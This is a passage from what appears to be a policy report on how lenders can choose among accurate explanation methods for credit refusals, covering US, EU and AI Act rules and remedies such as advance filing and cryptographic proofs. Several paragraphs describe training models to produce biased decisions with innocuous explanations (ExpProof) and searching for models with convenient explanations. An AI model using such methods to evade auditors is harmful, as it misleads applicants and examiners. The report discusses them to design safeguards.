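| Who gets the explanation | An applicant whom the lender refuses, or a borrower whose credit it worsens | A person who asks about a fully automated decision with significant effects | A person who asks about a decision with significant effects that relied on a high-risk system |
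| Required content | The specific principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Choice of method | Open, within limits | Not specified | Not specified |

### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Congress added the duty to give reasons when it amended the Act in 1976. Shanklin and colleagues find in the legislative history that the duty was meant to show applicants where they had fallen short and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves.

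A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days after receiving a complete application. If it refuses the application, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives its specific reasons or tells the applicant she can ask for them.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this part of Regulation B, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can list only factors the system scored, and it cannot leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if that factor's relevance is not obvious. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusing her, the lender has to tell her.

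A lender cannot list a factor that its model ignored, whether the factor comes from conditional SHAP or a simpler stand-in model.

When a lender uses both a model and human reviewers, the interpretation also requires the reasons to come from the stage at which the applicant was refused. If she passed the model but a reviewer refused her, the reasons must come from the reviewer's assessment, even if the model scored the same factors. When a single fact such as bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

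Lenders have more freedom in how they word the reasons. They need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can list "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. This can hide a serious disagreement between explanations. In the earlier LIME example, changing the width of the neighbourhood changed the reason from too few credit accounts to too many, and a letter that listed only "number of credit accounts" would cover both.

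A lender that refused someone because of overdue debts in her credit report must mention the debts, not just the report. Lenders may give any number of reasons, although the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Some applicants receive a second list under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that used a credit score in refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. This list does not replace the principal reasons. Both lists can be correct even if they differ, because a credit score and a lender's own model may weigh the same record differently.

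If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also identify the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The applicant can then check the report for errors, including errors about factors her refusal letter doesn't mention.

### Two approved benchmarks and two sets of reasons

Regulation B does not require any one method for selecting the principal reasons. The CFPB interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods for a scoring system. In the first, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. In the second, the lender compares it with the average for all applicants. In both, the reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

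The table applies both methods to an imaginary scorecard on which higher scores are better and the passing score is 200.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 40 | 45 | 5 | 70 | 30 |
| Use of available credit | 35 | 60 | 25 | 50 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
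| Recent inquiries | 25 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 10 |
| **Total** | **140** | **200** | **60** | **220** | **80** |

Under the first method, a letter giving two reasons would list use of credit and recent inquiries. Under the second, it would list missed payments and length of credit history. The people who barely passed also had poor payment records, but they compensated by borrowing little and seldom applying for credit. The applicant's payment record is therefore ordinary compared with theirs but bad compared with everyone else's.

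A letter with four reasons would cover everything on this short scorecard, but for a model with hundreds of factors, someone would still have to choose which reasons to give.

Each method involves further choices. The interpretation does not define "slightly above" the passing score, and it allows the lender to calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. A lender could therefore compare this year's applicants with people who applied several years ago, when typical borrowing was different.

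Other methods are acceptable if their results are "substantially similar" to those of either example. The two examples can produce letters with no reasons in common, so a method can differ greatly from one and still be acceptable because it resembles the other. The interpretation also does not specify how to measure similarity, and the same two explanations can agree by 25% or 80% depending on the measure.

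The requirement may still exclude some methods that researchers could defend. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the main reason changed for almost a third of applicants when they were compared with the near-passers who most resembled them instead of a random group. The random group is close to the first official example, so an examiner could reasonably object that results from the other group were not substantially similar.

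### How much discretion this leaves

Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation properly defines a principal reason. The two example methods come from an interpretation first published in 1985, and it is unclear whether lenders use them. Both methods look for an applicant's greatest deficiencies compared with an average, rather than the smallest change that would get her approved.

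The same researchers caution against turning the examples into an exact formula. Legal terms are often ambiguous so that courts can interpret them later, and a formula could wrongly suggest that the law had already settled the question. Lenders can for now decide for themselves what "principal" means, but on this view that freedom is partly provisional, since a court could give the word a narrower meaning.

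The official examples are also hard to apply to complex models because they depend on each factor having its own score, as it does on a scorecard. With a complex model, the lender first has to divide the result among the factors. The examples contain no rule for dividing joint effects, so the lender cannot tell from them whether Baseline Shapley or one-at-a-time replacement gives the right scores to compare.

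It is also unclear whether a lender could use a counterfactual for its notice. Barocas and colleagues note that Congress wanted applicants to learn how their credit was deficient, which a counterfactual can help them do. But the easiest way to get approved might be to request a slightly smaller loan, even if missed payments counted most against the applicant. A letter that mentioned only the loan size would give useful advice but probably break the rule against excluding a principal reason.

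### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB issued two circulars about the notice requirements and modern credit models. Shanklin and colleagues cite them to support the point that complex algorithms do not reduce a lender's duty to give accurate reasons. The second, from 2023, also covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons such as insufficient income. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

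The withdrawal did not change the statute, the regulation or the official interpretation, so lenders that use complex models must still give accurate reasons. But it removed the CFPB's clearest statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from this requirement. Neither circular had told lenders how to choose between two accurate explanations.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB made a more substantial change by publishing a rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. The test covered disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Such a policy could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The CFPB now takes the position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

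The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but Shanklin and colleagues confirm that it left the notice requirements in place.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in Washington on 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations argue that the bureau's position contradicts fifty years of authority from Congress, regulators and courts. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog. In the blog's view, an appeal is likely whoever wins, and the Supreme Court may well side with the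 CFPB because ECOA lacks the wording that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It challenges the same three sets of changes. That dispute does not involve the duty to give reasons, so the notice requirements should survive whichever side wins.

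From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. Banks will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. In the opening example, an applicant could then find the wrong borrowing figure even if her letter mentioned only missed payments and inquiries. The bank could still choose its explanation, but the choice would do less harm to people with errors in their files.

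### Stated reasons as evidence of discrimination

Under the effects test, an applicant or regulator could build a case mainly on a factor's harmful effect on large numbers of people, though a refusal letter might help to identify the factor. A claim under the new version of Regulation B has to show intentional discrimination. Cooley notes that lenders still cannot treat people differently because of a protected characteristic, or use a neutral factor as a proxy intended to favour or disadvantage a group.

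The reasons a lender gives therefore matter more as evidence than before. If a stated reason is false, a court may infer that the lender was hiding the real one. The CFPB treated Citibank's stated reasons this way.

A shopped explanation is much weaker evidence because its reasons are true. Suppose a model uses both sex and missed payments, and a lender selects an explanation that mentions only missed payments. An expert testing this reason would confirm that missed payments affected the score. The explanation could then help the lender's defence, even though the lender chose it to hide the effect of sex. Barocas and colleagues raise a similar concern that counterfactual explanations can hide that a decision depended largely on race and lead the applicant to believe it depended on things she could change.

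The explanations that the lender rejected would be more revealing. If they showed that the model used sex directly, they would point to unlawful treatment, whatever the letter contained. They would prove less if the model used a proxy. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS. An explanation that ranked rent records highest might show that the lender knew how important they were. But the new rule requires that a lender use a factor in order to disadvantage a group, so knowing that it has that effect is not enough.

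The change in the law gives lenders less reason under ECOA to shop for an explanation that hides a neutral factor disadvantaging a protected group, because the factor's effect alone no longer breaks the CFPB's rules. They have more reason to hide anything that suggests intentional discrimination, which an ECOA discrimination claim now depends on. State fair lending laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on effects, so a mortgage lender, or a lender in a state with such a law, could still want to keep a neutral factor such as the college default rate in the Earnest case out of its letters.

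### The European right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that an organisation makes without real human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A European borrower uses this right by asking for access to her data, whereas an American applicant must receive the reasons or be told that she can request them.

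The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had rated her credit as inadequate. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least had not properly explained why it could not. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

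In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to produce the result. The explanation must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible (datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A complicated formula or algorithm is not enough by itself (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*).

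In the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This supports Wachter and colleagues' argument that counterfactuals could meet the GDPR's requirements. However, the court did not choose between attributions and counterfactuals, or specify which change a company should describe when several would have altered the result.

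The words "actually applied" limit which explanations a firm can give. A firm that fairwashes its model by handing over a simpler rule list has not described the procedure it used, however often the list and the model agree. The words restrict a firm less when it chooses between accurate explanations, as Bob did when he didn't tell Alice that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

Alice could reply that her sex was also part of the data Bob's model used, so an account of the principles applied to her data should include it. This is a plausible reading of the judgment, and the GDPR's general duty to process data fairly and transparently supports it. Bob could answer that the explanation must also be concise, and nobody can concisely describe the effect of every item in a large model. That defence would be reasonable for a minor factor but much weaker for one that was enough to reverse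 the decision.

The judgment also requires a company that withholds information from a customer as a trade secret to submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. An authority that obtained the model this way could run other explanation methods on it, but it would not see which results the company had rejected.

### Article 86 and its date

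The AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful" explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that developed it. The developer must give the deployer instructions with the information it needs. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

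Article 86 of the AI Act matters most when a person makes the final decision. If a bank employee considers a model's score along with other documents, the decision may fall outside the GDPR's provision on automated decisions, but the AI Act could still require the bank to explain the score's role. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Like the GDPR, it does not require a particular explanation method.

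It is not entirely clear when the right to an explanation starts to apply. The AI Act's main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as credit to 2 December 2027. But according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

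That reading is hard to apply in practice because the right exists only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. A lender could argue that its model does not count as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and that Article 86 therefore does not cover it before then. This argument is probably strong enough to make the later date the realistic one for credit decisions, but a lender that ignored an earlier request for an explanation would be taking a legal risk.

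Even after the later date, the Act may not apply to every model. High-risk systems already in use before that date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A lender with an older model could therefore claim more time, although it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

### Whether explainer shopping breaks these rules

Choosing the most favourable of several accurate explanations does not, by itself, clearly breach any of these laws. In the scorecard example, a lender could calculate the reasons under both American benchmarks, decide it would rather not discuss missed payments, and send the letter that uses people who had just passed as the benchmark. That letter would accurately describe factors the model scored and follow a method that the official interpretation expressly allows.

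A principal reason probably means one that the lender's chosen method identifies, because either of the two example methods is sufficient under the interpretation. An applicant could object that the lender left out a principal reason, since it knew that missed payments ranked first under the other approved method. But if a factor had to appear whenever either method selected it, a lender that used only one method could break the rule without knowing it.

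Her case would be stronger if the lender switched methods from one applicant to the next. The lender would then really be running both methods and using whichever gave the more convenient reasons, which is not a method the interpretation describes. Even so, each letter would exactly match one of the approved examples. Regulation B does not expressly require a lender to use the same method for everyone, and no court or regulator appears to have decided whether switching for convenience is lawful.

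The lender would face more legal risk if it used a method unlike either example. Suppose it tried several versions of SHAP and chose the only one that left out missed payments. The reported factors might all be real, but the letter could fail the requirement for substantially similar results, and an examiner could argue that it omitted a principal reason. The examiner would not need to prove why the lender chose that version.

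Choosing a model because it produces convenient reasons is harder to challenge under the notice rules. Those rules require the lender's reasons to be accurate for the model it used to refuse the applicant, but they don't limit which accurate model it adopts. A claim would have to rely on discrimination law instead, for example by showing that the lender chose the model because one of its factors worked as a proxy for race.

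In Europe, the legal risk depends more on what the explanation leaves out. An explanation that omits a decisive factor such as sex could be an incomplete account of the principles applied or of the decision's main elements. Choosing between two reasonable ways of dividing a joint effect among several factors would be much easier to defend.

General bans on deceiving customers might cover some cases that these laws miss. American law prohibits deceptive practices in consumer finance, and even a literally true statement can be deceptive if it misleads people. An applicant might argue that a letter listing two reasons implied that no other factor mattered as much. The lender would reply that it had followed an official example. That is a strong defence unless the lender also falsely told the applicant or an examiner that it had used the same method for everybody.

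## Rules that fix the explanation method in advance

Explainer shopping depends on seeing the results before choosing a method, so an obvious remedy is to make the firm choose first. Hinns and colleagues favour this because auditors can rarely detect cherry-picking afterwards. They recommend that firms declare their full explanation specification and that regulators agree on standard specifications. They do not propose a register, a procedure for changing a declared specification, or an organisation to run either. The rule below adds those parts, which were devised here and modelled on the registration of clinical trials and the disclosures American companies make when they change auditors. No regulator appears to have tried them.

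### A filing rule, step by step

Before using a model to make any decisions, the lender files its explanation specification with a regulator. The filing lists the model version, explanation method, reference profile, all settings, any random seeds, and the rule for ranking reasons and breaking ties. It also specifies how many reasons each letter will include, which phrase stands for each feature, and which applications an employee will review by hand. The regulator dates the filing and keeps every later version.

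The reasons in every refusal letter must then come from the filed method. If an examiner reruns the procedure and gets reasons different from those in the letter, she has found a breach and does not need to prove why the lender departed from its method. Keeping to one method would be a new duty for American lenders.

A lender that wants to change its method files the new version, gives a reason and waits, say, 90 days. During that time it runs both methods on every refusal but keeps sending the old method's reasons, so it cannot switch in response to one complaint. It then reports how often the two methods gave different main reasons and which factors appeared more or less often under the new one. Suppose the default rate at the applicant's college appeared in 18% of letters under the old method and would appear in 3% under the new one. The lender might say that it wanted faster software,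 but the examiner could ask why that factor would appear so much less often.

When a lender replaces its model, the old one keeps making the decisions during the 90 days, while the new one scores the same applications only for comparison.

### One refused applicant under the rule

The applicant in the opening example had 3 points from missed payments, 2.5 from inquiries, and 4 from the combination of a short credit history and heavy borrowing. Suppose her lender has filed Baseline Shapley, a fixed reference profile, three reasons per letter, and a tie-breaking list that puts borrowing ahead of credit history. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and borrowing tie at 2 points each, and her letter names missed payments, inquiries and heavy borrowing.

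| What the lender might prefer to do | Whether the filing allows it |
|---|---|
| Send the explanation with the fewest changes | No |
| Compare her with a different reference profile | No |
| Name credit history instead of borrowing | No, the list settles the tie |
| Send only two reasons | No |
| Pass her to an employee, whose own reasons would go in the letter | Only if she meets the filed conditions for manual review |
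| Use another method, model or tie list for everybody | Yes, before filing or through a recorded change |

If the borrowing figure in her file were wrong, this letter would give her a reason to check it, but a letter based on the reverse tie list would not. The rule makes the lender treat all tied applicants alike, whether or not the order it filed is sensible.

The last row of the table shows the rule's main weakness. A lender can try every method on last year's applicants and file the one it likes best. It can quickly do the same with models. Sharma and colleagues built a search that aimed for both accuracy and a convenient explanation. On datasets that allowed such manipulation, the search took an average of six minutes to find a model accurate enough to defend, about a tenth of the time needed to find one among the results of an ordinary automated search.

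Filing still reduces what the lender gains, because it has to use the same method for every applicant. Suppose it wants to avoid mentioning a certain factor in 1,000 refusal letters. The factor appears in 300 letters under one method and 250 under another, and 100 of those letters include it whichever method is used. A lender that can choose a method for each letter has to mention the factor only 100 times, while a lender that must file one method has to mention it at least 250 times.

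A method that suits most applicants can also be wrong for some. Baseline Shapley splits the largest penalty in this applicant's score and ranks both halves below inquiries, and an employee who noticed this would not be allowed to write a better letter. The lender could file exceptions for foreseeable cases and have its software apply them automatically. One exception might treat two factors as one reason when their joint effect is larger than any single contribution. Here the joint effect is 4 and the largest single contribution is 3, so the letter would begin with the combination of short history and heavy borrowing.

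Lenders need some discretion to correct unforeseen errors, since an American lender must send accurate reasons whatever method it has filed. The rule could let the lender add a reason to the explanation that the filed method produces, but remove one only if it was false. The lender would log each correction, so that an examiner could see whether the corrections kept removing the same awkward factor.

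### Seeds, computing budgets and shared standards

To make a procedure repeatable when the method involves chance, Hinns and colleagues would require the provider to declare a set of seeds in advance or combine the results from several seeds. In the earlier example of a sampled SHAP figure, reporting the lowest of six runs lowered the expected figure from 2 to about 1.4. If the lender had to report the average of the six instead, the expected figure would be 2, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

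A seed is harder to exploit than most other settings once the lender has filed it, because the lender does not yet know who will apply. A seed that selects the people in the reference profile is easier to exploit, because it affects every applicant's explanation. Having to file this seed would not stop the lender from trying many on old data first.

The amount of computing also matters, because a longer search may find a different counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the search by number of evaluations or steps instead of minutes, because a faster computer completes more of the search in the same time. If a time limit is unavoidable, the provider should also report its hardware. Hinns and colleagues ask software developers to let users control every seed and to remove hidden sources of randomness. Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much the results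 depend on its seeds and settings.

Their advice to regulators is more ambitious. They want each sector, such as banking, to agree on standards for the types of model, the counterfactual methods, the features an explanation may change, the ranking rule and the form of the report. A shared standard would do more than filing to prevent a lender from shopping for a method in advance, because the lender would no longer pick its own.

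But a standard can outlast the technology it was written for. The two example methods for Regulation B, written with scorecards in mind, are already hard to apply to complex models. An expiry date would at least force a standard's authors to reconsider it.

Lenders could also build models to suit the standard. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe how a firm can train a model to make biased predictions and still produce innocuous explanations. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, which in simplified form becomes

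prediction error + λ × size of the unwanted attribution

The attribution is the value the known explanation method would assign to the awkward factor, and λ determines how much accuracy the firm will give up to keep that attribution small. Under a sector standard, every lender knows which method to train against. Examiners could test some decisions with methods outside the standard, since a model trained to look harmless under one method may not look harmless under another.

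### Proving compliance without revealing the model

An examiner can rerun a filed procedure if the lender gives her the model. Applicants and the public usually cannot, because lenders keep their models secret. Yadav and colleagues show how cryptography could let an applicant check her explanation anyway.

In this system, the bank first commits to the model's weights by publishing a short string computed from them. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot later produce different weights that match it. The model's type and layout are public. The bank can either publish the explanation method's settings or commit to them in the same way.

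For each applicant, the bank then supplies a decision, an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank ran the stated version of LIME correctly on the committed model, without revealing the private numbers used in the calculation. If the bank used one model for decisions and another for explanations, the proof would fail. The same commitment would stop a firm from showing an auditor a different model from the one it uses for customers.

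The system also prevents the bank from choosing the seed. The bank commits to a random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and their sum determines which altered copies of her record LIME uses. Neither side can control the sum, so the bank cannot rerun LIME until it gets an explanation it likes.

Proving every step of LIME's fitting procedure would be slow, so the bank proves only that the finished fit is close to the best possible one. If l is the error of the bank's fit, including LIME's penalty for complexity, and l* is the lowest error any fit could achieve, a related calculation gives a number g that is never greater than l*. It follows that

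l − l* ≤ l − g

If the proof shows that l − g is tiny, the bank's fit must be nearly optimal, and nobody has to calculate l* itself.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets, including German Credit, using a server with 64 processors. The table gives the average resource use for a neural network. BorderLIME, a variant of LIME, first finds a nearby point where the model's decision changes, then explains the model's behaviour there. This helps with applicants far from the approval threshold, for whom ordinary LIME may sample only refusals and so produce no useful explanation.

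| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Other versions of ordinary LIME took up to about a minute and a half. These times are short enough for refusal letters, which a lender has 30 days to send. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees, while lenders may combine hundreds of trees. Larger models would take longer, and the tests do not show how much longer.

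LIME's weaknesses with tree-based models also make it a doubtful choice for refusal letters. In related work, *ZK-Value* (2026) describes a proof system for Shapley scores that measure how much each training record is worth to a model. The system saves effort by committing to counts for groups of similar records instead of to every pair of records. A lender could not use it for refusal letters as it stands, because the scores do not explain individual decisions.

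A valid proof shows that the bank followed the procedure it committed to, but not how the bank chose that procedure. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also cannot detect a model trained to give innocuous explanations. The applicant also needs to know which figures the bank entered for her. In Yadav and colleagues' system she supplies them herself, but a lender takes many of them from a credit report.

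### What trial registration achieved

Medicine has used advance filing for decades. A clinical trial measures many outcomes, and researchers who choose which to emphasise after seeing the results can make an ineffective drug look useful. Registration requires them to name in advance the primary outcome, by which they will judge the treatment.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

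Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to promote those results, 12 to 14 trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This is the study's most direct sign that registration took an option away from researchers.

The timing is much weaker evidence. Registration and publication date coincide completely in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the fall. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder to show an added benefit from a new treatment, and the funding institute became more closely involved in running trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had begun in the 1990s, and Kaplan and Irvin checked only that they had registered before publication, which doesn't establish that they registered before anyone saw results.

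Some other explanations for the decline fit less well. The share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed. The decline also did not come only from a move away from easier targets such as blood pressure. Among the trials Kaplan and Irvin list with death or another clinical event as the primary outcome, 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. They nevertheless say their design cannot show that registration caused the decline.

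A study of drug companies is a closer parallel to a lender with something to gain. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different sponsors. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial. Much of the difference seemed to come from leaving unfavourable trials unpublished, which resembles discarding unwanted explanations. The manufacturers' advantage shrank after leading medical journals began to require trial registration in 2005, and it was smaller among registered trials. Other transparency rules took effect in the same years, so Oostrom could not fully separate their effects from those of registration.

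The content of a filing also seems to matter. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, analysed 15,992 test results from experiments published in 15 economics journals. They found no sign that registration by itself reduced selective reporting, but they found less of it where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan. A lender that filed only "we use SHAP" would keep nearly all its discretion. Brodeur and colleagues add that the benefit might disappear if plans became compulsory, since researchers now file them by choice.

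### Registration without enforcement

Many researchers register a primary outcome and then report a different one. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed earlier studies of this problem, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* found discrepancies in 104 of 212 trials, and only 16 of those 104 justified the change in their report.

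In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, Forbes, Lackey and colleagues (2026) used the saved versions of registry entries to see when such changes happened. Of 54 trials, 51 had substantial changes to their registered outcomes. Many of these changes only made an outcome more specific, but 26 trials had a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or redefining it. In 50 of the 51 trials, researchers recorded the changes after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome or had published the results. In 46, they did not acknowledge the changes in either the registry entry or the article.

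Lenders could also get around the rule by filing late. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 49 of 101 trials had been registered retrospectively. A register of explanations could prevent this by treating a letter as valid only if the lender had filed its specification before the decision date.

American law also requires many trials to post their results, but the FDA, which regulates medicines, rarely punishes those that do not. The FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies that very probably had to report them. It had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on noncompliance shows no fine for any of the eight notices.

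Lenders might comply better than researchers have. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* reports that 7.8% of industry-sponsored trials were not properly registered, compared with about a quarter of other trials, and Forbes and colleagues found fewer major changes in trials with industry funding. Companies with compliance departments may be better at following filing rules. Explanations are also easier to check than trial reports, because software can rerun a refusal and compare the reasons, whereas a person has to judge whether two descriptions of a trial outcome match.

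### Who could run the register and what it would cost

In the United States, the CFPB would be the natural agency to run the filing system, because it writes Regulation B and examines large lenders. But it spent 2025 withdrawing guidance, so it seems unlikely to create a new filing duty soon. A state could start on a smaller scale. Massachusetts, for example, could add the explanation specification to the model inventory it already requires of Earnest. In Europe, the authorities that enforce the AI Act could hold the filings for high-risk systems.

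The operator would not need to store every lender's model. A lender could file a commitment to its model, keep the model, and hand it over during an examination. The examiner would recompute the commitment string to confirm that she had the right version. This would protect trade secrets and take very little computation. The lender would need zero-knowledge proofs only if applicants were to check their own letters.

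Staff time would probably be the largest expense, and it would burden small lenders most. Suppose a filing takes 80 hours to prepare. That is less than two seconds per refusal for a lender that refuses 200,000 people a year, but 2.4 minutes for one that refuses 2,000. If the smaller lender also produced a proof for each refusal, at 1.5 minutes each, it would need 50 hours of server time a year. A larger model than those in the ExpProof tests would need more.

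When small lenders buy their models and explanation software, the vendor could file one specification for each version of its product, and each lender could file a short form naming the version and any settings it had changed. This would save money but give the vendor's default settings even more influence, which increases the risk of catering. A lender with a simple scorecard would have to file little more than the points table, the group of applicants it uses for comparison, and its rule for ties.

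## Rules that disclose the disagreement, move the choice or restrict the model

Requiring a lender to file its explanation method in advance stops it from changing the method after seeing a result, but the lender still picks the method. Other rules would require the lender to report the results of rival methods, combine those results, let somebody else choose the method, or use a model simple enough to need no separate explanation.

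### Disclosing every leading reason

A disclosure rule would require a refusal letter to include every reason that ranks high under any approved method. In the opening example, Baseline Shapley ranks missed payments and inquiries highest, and one-at-a-time replacement ranks credit history and heavy borrowing highest. The letter would list all four, so the applicant would have a reason to check her borrowing figure whichever method the lender preferred.

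The lender could also give a range for each factor. Missed payments would have 3 points and inquiries 2.5, while credit history and borrowing would each have 2 to 4. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes a stricter rule for sets of good models, ranking one feature above another only if all the models agree. Under that rule, these two methods would support only one comparison, that missed payments rank above inquiries. This doesn't hide the disagreement, but it gives the applicant little help because it leaves out credit history and borrowing, the two factors that could each have reversed the refusal alone.

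*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) provides evidence for naming several reasons for a refusal. The study tested explanations that language models wrote for refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. The language model's explanation was true but mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, the home would still disqualify it.

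Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. When several reasons are each enough for a refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one fact from every reason. A single reason is therefore recourse-valid only if it shares a fact with each of the others. In six of the seven rule systems, at least 95% of the refusals with two or more such reasons had no single reason that was recourse-valid.

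The study covered 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. For the smaller models, citing a true reason predicted useful advice very well when the refusal had only one reason (an AUROC of 0.93), but no better than chance when it had several (0.49). Explanations that fully covered one reason were recourse-valid 49% of the time, compared with 75% for those that covered two or more.

Asking for every rule that caused the refusal improved the results of all 14 models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. The smaller models then cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and for most of them a larger share of those facts were irrelevant. They still succeeded in only 43% of refusals with four or more reasons. When Arunkumar V gave three models a complete list of reasons calculated from the rules, they averaged 95%. A lender that uses a language model to write letters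 should therefore have other software work out the reasons first.

Credit scores differ from these rules because partial improvements add up. The applicant in the opening example needs to lose 3.5 points. Clearing her missed payments removes 3, so she would be refused again, but clearing the inquiries as well removes 5.5 in total. She would still have been refused if she had acted on a letter that named only her largest Shapley share.

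The main drawback of disclosure is that the list of reasons can be long. The twelve methods that Brughmans and colleagues compared could together include about 73% of features in their explanations. At that rate, a letter covering all twelve methods would list about 15 features for a model that uses 20, and a lender could hide an awkward reason among them. The rule therefore needs a short list of approved methods, and whoever writes that list has considerable power over the letters' contents.

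With only two methods, the burden may be small. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, so a list covering both would have 12 features. The order differed much more. LIME's top feature, which concerned home ownership, ranked eleventh under SHAP. These rankings summarise many cases, so the overlap for one applicant could be lower.

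A short letter could give the combined leading reasons and offer the full figures on request. Arunkumar V suggests that an explanation should at least indicate when more than one reason applies. That would take one sentence, and the applicant would know that fixing the first reason might not be enough. Full disclosure makes less sense for computer access controls, where a list of every failed rule could help an attacker.

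### Averaging explanations and training for agreement

A lender could combine conflicting results instead of listing them. In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) convert each method's scores to ranks and average the ranks, giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. The table shows a simpler average of the points in the opening example.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley | One at a time | Average |
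|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
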